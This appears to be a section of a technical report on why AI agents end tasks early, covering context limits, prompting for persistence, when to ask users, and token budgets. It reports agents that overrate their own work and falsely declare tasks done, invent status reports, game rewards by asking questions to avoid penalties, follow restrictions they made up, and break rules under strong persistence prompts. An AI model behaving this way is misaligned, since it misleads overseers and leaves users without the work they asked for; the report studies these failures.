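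Newer models still differ in how they respond to limited context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for compacting their own history and warned them when the window was almost full. With a 64,000-token window, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its final answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted and continued. The warning was true, and an agent that already has the evidence it needs may be right to answer. But with small windows, Opus 5.5 scored lower when it managed its own history than when the harness compacted automatically, so answering at the warning may have lowered its score.

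The wording of the prompt also strongly affected when the models compacted their context. The prompt normally included an instruction to consider compacting only when the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token window, compared with about 84% with it. Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction, but did so at 16% without it. An evaluator who suspects context anxiety should therefore check the harness's instructions about context space before attributing the behavior to the model.

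### Lenient self-assessment

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to respond by "confidently praising" it, even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can determine whether a page looks good, but it also occurred on tasks with checkable results.

Overrating its own work leads an agent to false completion because the agent decides when the work is good enough. An agent that overrates a half-working program has no reason to continue, and its final message repeats the same judgement, not necessarily with any intent to deceive. Asking it to check once more may not help if it applies the same low standard.

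In an example from Anthropic, a single agent running Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making simple video games. The result looked reasonable at first, and the characters appeared on screen, but they didn't respond to input. The connection between the characters and the game engine was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

Anthropic then used a harness with one agent to plan, one to build and one to test the program by clicking through it as a user would. The resulting game was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. The planning and the division into stages had changed too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate tester contributed.

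A separate judge can also be lenient. At first, Anthropic's testing agent found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Making it strict enough took several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its prompt. Anthropic found this much easier than making the building agent critical of its own work.

The tester remained useful with the later Opus 4.6. In a run that took about four hours and cost $124, the building agent made a browser-based music studio, tested it and handed it over. The tester found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound. But Anthropic judged the tester to be unnecessary overhead for tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably by itself.

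*When May an Agent Stop?* isolates the decision to stop more cleanly, with a comparison that changed only the rule for ending a run and kept the planner, prompt, tools and starting points the same. Requiring evidence before a run could end eliminated premature stops. The requirement also worked on kinds of fault that were new to the system, where premature stops fell from 6 of 18 runs to none. The tasks were synthetic, but the result supports the idea that a weak check on completion can cause early stops.

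Lenient judgement may also explain the results of Qwen3-Thinking on *NL2Repo-Bench*. The model called the finishing tool within 100 turns in 49% of tasks and passed only 13.8% of the tests. *NL2Repo-Bench* hypothesizes that the model concluded in its reasoning that the code was correct and therefore didn't run it. The tool counts fit this hypothesis, because the model made about 2.3 edits per command, compared with 1.6 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 also did badly, and no experiment forced Qwen3-Thinking to run its code before finishing.

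### Effects of training

Users complained about unfinished work before agents were common. In late 2023, many reported that GPT-4 had become "lazy", writing part of a program and then leaving a comment where the rest should go or telling the user to complete it. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the behaviour was unintentional, and that it was looking into a fix. In January 2024 it released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was meant to reduce such cases. OpenAI did not publish a cause, so we can't tell from this episode whether training was responsible.

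There is still little evidence that rewards for brevity make today's commercial agents stop early. Developers rarely publish their rewards or release two versions of a model that differ in only one reward. Smaller experiments do show that a reward can affect when a model stops.

*ASTRA* (2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary agent work. It trained tool-using agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and varied only the reward, keeping the starting model, data and settings the same. The number of turns rose sharply when the reward counted only solved sub-tasks, and dropped sharply when it measured only how well the agent avoided wrong or irrelevant tool calls. Training eventually collapsed under both rewards but stayed stable under one that combined them. This is good evidence that punishing unnecessary actions can shorten runs, but an experimental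 model whose training is collapsing may behave quite differently from a finished product.

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two rewards for stopping in a model that makes an image, inspects it and either edits it or declares it done. The original reward subtracted 0.5 points for declaring a wrong image done and gave no bonus for declaring a correct one done, so stopping broke even only if the model was certain the image was correct. The alternative added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one, so stopping broke even at a 50% chance that the image was correct.

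With the alternative reward, final accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and in 112 of the 116 remaining failures the model had declared a wrong image done. The two versions started from the same model and random seed. But the alternative added two rewards at once, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone.

Length penalties have a similar effect on models that reason in text without using tools. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the penalty began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and removed the whole reward at 16,000. The model learned to stop at about 4,000 tokens on average, half the length at which the penalty began, and its accuracy was 20.9%, compared with 24.6% without the penalty.

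*DLER* (2025) observed something similar in a model that was allowed 4,000 tokens but settled at about 2,000. Early in training, none of the model's 16 attempts at each of about half the problems received a reward, in some cases because the limit cut them off. The model therefore learned mainly from easy problems, which short answers could solve. An agent trained under tight limits might learn to keep its runs short in the same way, but neither of these experiments tested agents.

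Training can also produce a habit of asking questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor trained its Composer model on the reactions of real users. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. In a transcript, such a question would look like ordinary politeness or caution.

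The public part of Kimi K3's reward includes a penalty for overly long runs. Devoto and colleagues conjecture that the penalty taught the model to save tokens even when it has space left, which would explain why it compacts so early. They did not compare versions of the model trained with and without the penalty.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat training runs that hit a limit. An earlier project, DeepSWE, excluded these runs from model updates and found that training became more stable. When *SWE-Master* (2026) tried the same method, the reward declined steadily until training collapsed, whereas a different reward design produced steady improvement and longer runs. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to its harder data and its starting model, which had already learned from examples of long tasks. If that is correct, the same training rule could have opposite effects on how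 long different agents run.

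## Writing the goal, the expected effort and the rules for asking

Whoever writes the task can remove some causes of early stopping before the run begins. An agent has little reason to ask for approval if it is told that nobody will reply, and it is harder for the agent to overrate its work if the instruction names a test that the work must pass. For a long unattended run, the instruction should state the required outcome, the check that proves it, the expected effort and the decisions that need a person.

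### Rewriting a vague task

Suppose a company's nightly sales report takes 40 minutes to run, and a manager writes to an agent: "The sales report is slow. Can you take a look?" The agent could examine the program, list the likely causes and stop, which would be a good reply in a chat. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a general guide to the current Claude models, warns that a request to "suggest some changes" sometimes produces only suggestions, even when the user wanted the changes made. The first rewrite therefore describes the finished state:

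> Change the report program so that a full run takes less than 10 minutes, with exactly the same output.

If an agent is told only to make a program faster, it could cut the run time from 40 minutes to 38 and truthfully report success. When an outcome is hard to describe in words or numbers, the writer can point the agent to an example. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* recommends source code for this, even in a different programming language, because code carries more detail about structure than a screenshot.

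Next comes the check:

> Time three full runs on the sample data and use the median. Compare the output with the saved reference file. Report success only if both checks passed after your last edit.

Without the words "after your last edit", the agent could pass the checks, change the program again and rely on the old result. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria before it finishes, and finds that this reliably catches errors, especially in code and mathematics. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* adds an instruction to compare every progress claim with a tool result from the same session. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic gives no figures for either effect. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work without being told and may check too much if told to.

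The manager then has to say how much work the task deserves:

> Stop when you have met the 10-minute target. Until then, if one approach fails, try a substantially different one, and record the measured time for each. A similar report on the same server takes 6 minutes, so the target is realistic.

The last sentence belongs there only if it is true. It is meant to keep an agent from concluding after two failed attempts that the program can't run any faster. For an open-ended task, the manager could instead ask for the shortest time the agent can reach in six hours, which is closer to how AutoLab scores its tasks. Requiring a set number of attempts, such as five, is a weaker standard because an agent can meet it with trivial variations.

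That leaves the decisions:

> Nobody will read messages during the run. Make reversible choices yourself and list them at the end. Do not change the database structure or the production schedule. If you cannot meet the target without such a change, finish everything else and describe the change as a proposal.

While writing this, the manager may notice a question that hasn't been decided, such as whether the new output can differ in the last decimal place. Settling it before the run takes a minute, but an agent that runs into it in the third hour has to guess or stop.

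### The three reminders for GPT-4.1

OpenAI's April 2025 guide to GPT-4.1 recommends three reminders for every agent prompt. The first tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, and to end its turn only when it is sure it has. The second tells it to read files instead of guessing when it is unsure of their contents. The third, which is optional, tells it to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result afterwards. OpenAI reports that the three together raised GPT-4.1's score on an internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in open-source software, by "close to 20%".

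OpenAI reports this figure for all three reminders together, so it does not isolate the effect of the persistence reminder. OpenAI separately credits explicit planning with 4%, but gives no figure for the persistence or tool-use reminder alone. The effects may not be additive, because an agent that keeps going longer has more turns in which planning and reading files can help. Subtracting 4 from 20 therefore may not give the combined effect of the other two reminders.

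It is also unclear whether the 20% means percentage points or a relative gain. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in OpenAI's harness. If that is the score with the reminders, a gain of 20 points implies a score of 35% without them. A relative gain of 20% implies

55 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 46%,

which is a gain of only 9 points. The 4% for planning has the same ambiguity and could mean 4 points or about 2.

The full prompt behind OpenAI's highest score contains much more than the reminders. It tells the model that long thinking is fine and that the problem can definitely be solved without internet access, which addresses the belief that a task is impossible. It also tells the model to make every tool call it announces, which addresses accidental endings, and describes insufficient testing as the most common failure, which addresses lenient self-assessment. A developer can reasonably copy such a prompt,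 but its success doesn't show why the model had been stopping.

Four versions of the prompt would be enough to measure persistence. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Without the persistence reminder | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the other two reminders | 35% | 42% | 7 points |
| With the other two reminders | 44% | 55% | 11 points |

In this example, the persistence reminder adds 7 points by itself and 11 points when combined with the other reminders, so its effect depends on which other reminders are present. If the reminder raises the score but the agent itself still ends as many of its failed runs as before, the gain probably came from something other than fewer early stops.

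### How the advice has changed

OpenAI's later guides still treat early stopping as a problem. According to the *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), GPT-5 sometimes ended runs prematurely at its lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.1 may also stop before it has completed a long task, although a prompt can correct this. The suggested prompt tells the model to carry changes through to implementation and verification, and to be "extremely biased for action". It also tells the model that if the user asks whether to do something and the answer is yes, it should do it.

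The same guide has another rule for ending a turn, which is easier to check. The agent keeps a to-do list through a tool, and before ending its turn it must have finished every item or cancelled it with a reason. This is easier to check than whether a model is "sure" because a harness can inspect the list. However, the agent writes the list itself, so if it omits a requirement at the start, it can close every item and still leave the task unfinished.

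OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, warns that when the model can't tell what the user wants, it may suggest a next step and wait for the user to agree. OpenAI now advises that, if the model has authorisation, it should take the next step itself instead of finishing with a plan, a suggestion or a request for a routine decision. It should stop only for a significant change of scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision that the user has to make, or an irreversible or destructive action. OpenAI also suggests a higher effort setting for the final checks on long tasks (see "Setting token budgets and effort levels"). Unlike the GPT-4.1 guide, this guide doesn't report a measured effect for its prompts.

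Anthropic has found much the same behaviour in its own models. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that on complex unattended work, the model sometimes announces a next step without taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested. Anthropic recommends two additions to the system prompt, which holds the instructions for the whole session. The older one, which also appears in shorter form in the Fable 5 guide, tells the model to proceed with reversible actions and to check whether its last paragraph is a plan, a question or a promise. If it is, the model should do that work before ending its turn.

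Most of the benefit comes from this addition, and Anthropic attributes much of it to the opening sentence, which says that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions. Anthropic gives no numbers, but the finding supports the view that some agents stop because they expect a user to reply. However, Anthropic warns that the addition can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and the opening sentence would be false in a product where a user is present.

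The other addition makes the user's request the standard for judging the finished work. The model should not narrow, widen or replace the request without telling the user. If one part is blocked, the model should complete every other part and state exactly what it left out. This addition is meant for agents that do an easier version of the task, a problem that a general instruction to keep going would not fix.

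OpenAI's and Anthropic's sample prompts differ on some actions. If a user asks "should we delete the old branch?" and the answer is yes, a model following OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.1 should lean towards deleting it, while one following Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 should give its assessment and change nothing. Under OpenAI's prompt for GPT-6.2, the model may create draft pull requests without asking. Anthropic's sample for Claude Opus 4.6 requires confirmation before pushing code or commenting on a pull request, because other people can see the result. A developer who moves an agent from one company's model to the other's should therefore name such actions in the instruction and not rely on the word "reversible".

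More instructions do not always help. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. Anthropic had also found conflicting instructions within single requests, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. If a prompt contains an old line telling the agent to check with the user before making changes, deleting it may work better than adding one about persistence. Stronger appeals do not always help either. A prompt to "really try" failed in an experiment covered under "Making an agent continue after it stops".

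### When the agent should ask

A prompt that suppressed every pause could raise an agent's benchmark score and make it unsafe to use at work. In a test without a user, asking a question ends the run, and the agent usually fails the task. In real use, the same question may prevent the agent from deleting the wrong records. Anthropic deliberately trains some of this caution into Claude by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing pausing over assuming. The company recognises that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that always continues may misread what the user wanted.

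Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to guess wrong, what a wrong guess would cost to repair, and what it costs to wait. In simplified form, the agent should ask if

*p* × *C* > *W*,

where *p* is the chance that its assumption is wrong, *C* is the cost of repairing the damage and *W* is the cost of waiting for an answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong file format, and converting the files later would take 20 minutes. The expected cost of guessing is 2 minutes, so a 30-minute wait is not worth it. If the agent might instead delete the only copy of a year's records, *C* is so large that it should ask even when it is fairly confident. In an unattended run, *W* can be all the remaining work, but that doesn't make the deletion any safer.

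An agent can't estimate these quantities precisely, so an instruction should turn them into categories. This table combines the two vendors' current advice; the examples are invented.

| Situation | What the agent should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, reversible choice | Choose, continue and record the choice | Two software libraries would both work |
| Missing information that permitted tools can supply | Find it | The project's documentation gives the file format |
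| Work blocked on something only a person can supply | Finish all work that doesn't depend on it, then report exactly what is missing | A password for a payment test system |
| Change of scope | Complete what the original request allows and propose the change | The report can meet its target only with a new database |
| Irreversible or destructive act, or one that affects other people | Prepare it, but wait for approval | Deleting old records or emailing customers |

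The request itself can give approval. If the task is to email a particular notice to 50 named customers, the agent shouldn't ask again before sending it, but it should ask before adding another recipient. When a request is ambiguous, Anthropic advises the model to check in only if the different readings would lead to materially different work.

By this standard, one of Anthropic's own examples includes a question that may be unnecessary. Claude is submitting receipts from a business trip when the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. It pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If Claude already has permission to read the drive, it could just look, since reading the policy changes nothing. Asking would make sense if Claude were unsure whether it had permission.

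An agent that needs to ask a question can still do the work that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question and continue with that work. Without such a tool, the agent can do the work first and ask the question in the message that delivers the results. In the sales report example, it could rewrite the slow calculations, measure the gain and then ask about the database. An evaluator would still see a run that ended in a question, but with most of the work done.

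If a test includes irreversible actions, the evaluator has to provide a simulated person who can approve them or grant permission in advance. Otherwise, agents can score better by acting without approval. An agent that finishes all the permitted work and then stops before an unapproved irreversible action has not stopped early, even though the task is incomplete.

Instructions about approval can also interfere with the approval system. Anthropic's recommended text on payments tells Claude not to initiate or release any payment, even when a person says they have approved it. If the only payment tool in a harness waits for a person to confirm each call, the person sees a request only after Claude calls the tool. The text forbids that call, so the request never reaches the person. Anthropic suggests adding a separate tool for queuing payment requests or removing the two sentences that cause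 the conflict. It also warns that the text doesn't enforce anything, and recommends that a person approve every call to a tool that can move money. Human approval is especially important when the prompt also contains strong persistence instructions, which can lead agents to break rules, as "Limiting the harm and waste that persistence brings" describes.

### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most data on this question, covering millions of interactions in Claude Code and through Anthropic's API from late 2025 and early 2026. In 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Inexperienced users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where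 a turn is all the work between a user's message and Claude's next stop.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for its own stops. The third column applies the categories above to each reason.

| Reason for the stop | Share | When the question is needed |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The approaches lead to different results, or the choice is hard to undo |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent can't run the test or see the result itself |
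| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Different readings would lead to different work |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | Nearly always, if the work depends on them |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The action is irreversible, affects others or exceeds the request |

Anthropic did not measure how many of these questions were necessary. It takes the higher rate on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but says Claude may ask needlessly or stop at the wrong moments. Product features, such as a mode where Claude presents a plan for approval, may also affect the numbers. The sessions were interactive, so a user was normally there to choose between approaches. In an unattended test, a clearer instruction could prevent many of the stops in the table's largest group.

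Two other findings suggest that agents could often work longer without help. The 99.9th-percentile turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Users, tasks and the product all changed over those months, so the drop in interventions may not have caused the higher success rate.

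In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A rule that requires approval for irreversible actions might therefore seem to cost almost nothing. But long runs contain many actions. If each one had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the share of 200-action runs containing at least one would be

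1 − 0.992^200 ≈ 80%.

Irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work, so many coding runs would contain none and a customer service run might contain several. A developer can estimate how often the rule would make the agent stop and ask by counting irreversible actions in logs of the agent's tasks.

### Needless waiting and missing questions

Some agents wait even when nothing prevents them from acting. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as personal assistants responsible for matters such as insurance, housing and work over 60 simulated days. The agents had to find 192 problems on their own and resolve each before a deadline. Over three runs, their success rates ranged from 23.6% for Grok 4.6 to 61.6% for GPT-6 Astra. In nearly half of the 2,096 failures, the agent had obtained the main facts in time.

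The researchers assigned a primary cause to each of 1,936 failures, leaving out those due only to ordinary limits on actions or permissions. In 21.3%, the agent failed to take an available action or to adjust one that wasn't working. In another 18.9%, it followed a restriction it had made up. These accounted for 29.8% of Qwen's failures but only 2.4% of Astra's. Astra ran in a different harness from the other five systems, so the difference may not be due to the model alone.

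A restriction that an agent invents can last for days, as happened in one run with Qwen. On day 19 the agent requested a rent review and was told that its evidence did not match the required procedure. It guessed that a second record was missing and saved a note to retry once that record arrived. On day 24 it reported that it had not retried because the record still hadn't come, although nobody had asked for a second record. On another matter in the same run, the agent correctly waited a day for a quota to reset and then tried again.

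Agents can also mistake a ban on making commitments for a ban on asking questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-Max a false note that forbade contact with the relevant party. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with that note, and in 8 of 60 with a reworded note that meant the same thing. When the note correctly distinguished inquiries from commitments, the model inquired in all 60. In 360 control trials where contact really was forbidden, it never attempted any. Each trial covered only one interaction, so the results don't show whether the model would have finished the task. They are still good evidence that one precise sentence about permission can get an agent to ask a question when it would otherwise wait unnecessarily.

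The study's test of reminders is much weaker evidence. In two stalled cases, the researchers compared a general reminder to review unfinished work with a specific one to follow up, retry once an obstacle was gone, and try another permitted approach. The specific reminder led to an adequate action in one of three continuations in each case, and the general one in none. Only one of the six continuations with the specific reminder resolved the problem before its deadline.

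The opposite fault is failing to ask while somebody is there to answer. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies a demanding form of this. A simulated user has lasting preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, but doesn't volunteer them. The agent can ask about preferences while it helps the user with everyday tasks. Later, when the user is offline, the agent has to decide whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event.

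By default, eight models acted on the preference in 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks. When the researchers told them the relevant preference, they did so in 82.5% to 96.7%. General advice that the agent may ask about lasting preferences changed little: six of the eight models asked at most 0.14 such questions per session. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, rising from 20.1% to 32.0%, compared with 96.7% when told. It therefore recovered

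(32.0 − 20.1) ÷ (96.7 − 20.1) = 15.5%

of the gap. Wu and colleagues also tried requiring one question in every session. Seven of the models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions concerned a preference that mattered later. An instruction to ask more questions thus produced more questions, most of them useless.

This is a harsh test, because the current task never required the answers, and an agent following the table above would have had no reason to ask. Real users might also volunteer more than the simulated one did. But people who delegate an overnight run are also available only at the start. Anthropic suggests letting Claude Fable 5 define the scope of a hard task and ask clarifying questions before it starts work. Results from *Ask Now, Use Later* suggest that the agent's questions may miss many preferences, so users should also write down the ones they already know will matter.

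## Setting token budgets and effort levels

An agent may leave a task unfinished because the harness ends the run too soon, even if the instructions are well written, or because the agent itself stops after using only a fifth of a large budget. To tell which happened, an evaluator has to separate four things that people often group together as "budget" or "effort".

| | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
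| Cap | The limit at which the harness ends or pauses the run | 10 million tokens per run |
| Announced budget | What the agent knows about the limit | A countdown that shows 95,000 tokens left |
| Effort setting | A model parameter that changes how much the model reasons and works | Low, medium or high |
| Spending | What the run has used when it ends | 2.1 million tokens |

The evaluator chooses the cap, the announcement and the effort setting, and then measures the spending.

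### Announced budgets and effort settings

A cap works whether or not the agent knows about it. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, describes a spending cap on Anthropic's platform that pauses a session when its total cost reaches the limit. The developer can then raise or remove the limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a different feature, in which Claude sees a running countdown of its tokens and uses it to pace its work. The countdown is "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and Claude may exceed the budget to finish an action.

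Telling a model its token budget can make it stop early. Anthropic warns that Claude may decline a task, cut it down drastically or stop with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. In that case, it advises raising the budget before debugging anything else. Some harnesses also resend the whole conversation at every turn. If they subtract all of it from the remaining budget each time, the countdown falls too fast and Claude can wrap up early.

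The same error makes published budgets hard to compare. If each turn adds *a* tokens to the conversation and the run lasts *n* turns, the conversation ends up *a* × *n* tokens long. But a model that receives the whole conversation every time has processed

*a* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

tokens. With 2,000 tokens per turn and 100 turns, the first count gives 200,000 and the second 10.1 million. Anthropic's countdown counts each token once, while many evaluations cap the total of all input and output. "Ten million tokens" can therefore mean very different amounts of work.

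To measure the effect of telling an agent its token cap, an evaluator has to keep the cap the same and change only what the agent knows. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment that does this with coding agents, comparing a cap the agent isn't told about with the same cap announced to the agent. It adds a placebo group whose prompt contains a neutral sentence of the same length, because otherwise the effect of adding any sentence could be mistaken for the effect of stating the cap.

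Anthropic's *Effort* calls the effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Lower effort reduces both reasoning and tool calls, so it can shorten a run that is far below its token cap. In long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, at low effort. Raising the setting has diminishing returns. Claude Fable 5.2 gets most of the gain at "high", and the two levels above it help only on some tasks.

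Default effort levels can also mislead evaluators. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium. An evaluator who compares the two without setting the effort level may see shorter runs from Claude Opus 5.5 and conclude that it is less persistent, when part of the difference comes from the defaults.

### Which runs a higher cap can help

In the invented example under "Recording how runs end", 45 of the 200 runs failed at the token cap and 70 failed after the agent stopped by itself. A higher cap gives the 45 runs a chance to continue, so it can raise the score by at most

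45 ÷ 200 = 22.5 points.

A higher cap would not help the other 70, which ended before reaching it. The same calculation works for any evaluation that records how each run ended. On *BABA-Bench*, 219 of 1,974 runs failed at the cap, so a higher cap could have added at most 11 percentage points.

Raising an agent's search budget can have little effect on how much it searches. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 search calls with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100, and its accuracy barely changed. The agent stopped once it had a plausible answer, so most of the larger budget went unused.

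Removing budget caps helps some agents when the caps end many runs. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own ability at a task into a cheap, reusable artifact, and 21 of the 60 runs ended because the budget ran out. When the researchers repeated those runs, still stating the budget but no longer enforcing it, some agents improved substantially. Most still fell short, and some had delivered poor solutions without ever running out of budget.

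### The AI Security Institute's budget sweeps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done the most extensive work on how scores change with the token budget. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests run with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction to keep long runs going. Agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from November 2025 onwards made better use of the extra tokens than older models did.

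Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In AISI's illustration, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. The first doubling adds 2 million tokens per attempt, while the last adds 25 million. Single runs remained affordable, at about $10 on average, but a reliable estimate needs several attempts at each of many tasks.

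McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, using the same simple harness and ten runs per task. They also reused AISI's data from two cyber benchmarks with caps of 50 and 100 million tokens, which brought the total to 12 models.

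The table shows the average gain from raising the cap beyond what published evaluations usually allow. Where those evaluations use different caps, the gain is measured from the upper end of their range. The last column covers the runs where the agent got no feedback on its answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Runs that reached the tested cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
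| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 34.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0% |

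The two large gains came on benchmarks that usually have small token budgets. HealthBench's usual budget is also small, but its gain was almost zero, so scores under a small budget don't always understate ability. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured much smaller gains because they started from budgets of 7.3 and 16 million tokens, and most of the rise occurs below those budgets.

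#### Runs that a submission did not end

In this study, submitting an answer did not by itself end an agent's run. After each submission, the harness prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach, and it could submit up to 999 times. A run ended at the cap, or when a judge model rated at least three consecutive submissions as equivalent. In the half of the runs with feedback, a correct answer also ended the run. The study therefore combined large budgets with repeated prompts to continue.

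On SWE-Bench Pro, asking agents to improve their submissions seems to have mattered more than giving them extra tokens. Without feedback, the share of solved tasks rose by 12.7 percentage points between the agents' first submissions and their best ones, while raising the cap from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved if any submission was correct, which could reward lucky guesses, but agents on this benchmark tended to keep a correct answer once they found it. The agents probably stopped early on many first submissions, since they could improve on them when asked.

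#### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can also split a fixed token budget across several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full token cap they tested with ten runs at a tenth of that cap, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The ten short runs did better on all five benchmarks, by 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, 6.3 on TerminalBench, 18.9 on Humanity's Last Exam and 28.3 on HealthBench.

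Splitting a token budget across several short attempts helps only when each is long enough to make progress. Ten runs began to outperform a single run at a total of roughly 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only somewhere between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The newest models also gained less from restarting, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with a single long run. Ten attempts are useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. A test suite can check this for code, but there is no equivalent check for an open-ended medical question.

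#### Effects on time horizons

The token cap also affects estimates of a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a set success rate. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. One AISI test, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

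AISI estimates that one recent model's time horizon on shorter cyber tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so the budget also affects how fast the field appears to improve. Among models from the past year, the time-horizon trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

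### METR's comparison at 32 million tokens

By contrast, METR, a research group that estimates time horizons mainly from software tasks, found no significant difference between its own general harnesses and the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) reports this result for both Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

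METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. It worried that 8 million was too few for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, because the model's score was still rising near the cap. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed, so it concluded that the budget probably did not have a huge effect.

METR's results may differ from AISI's partly because METR's agents could end their own runs, while the harness that McFadyen and colleagues used sent agents back to work after each submission. If Opus 4.5 ended most of its runs before 8 million tokens, a cap of 32 million would have made little difference.

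The rising score near the cap seems to contradict this, but it may have risen because METR told the agents how many tokens they had left. METR notes that an agent short of tokens may "panic" and submit its work just before the end, which produces a late jump in the score. The same agent might submit the same work later if it were told it had a larger budget. A curve that is still rising at an announced limit is therefore weaker evidence that a larger budget would help than one that is still rising at a limit the agent doesn't know about.

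The effect of a larger budget depends on the tasks and the starting budget. On the two software benchmarks in AISI's study, raising the budget beyond 7 or 16 million tokens also gained very little. The large gains came in mathematics, expert questions and cybersecurity. AISI cautioned that METR's results might not match its own for all software tasks, and METR tested the larger budget on only one model, from November 2025.

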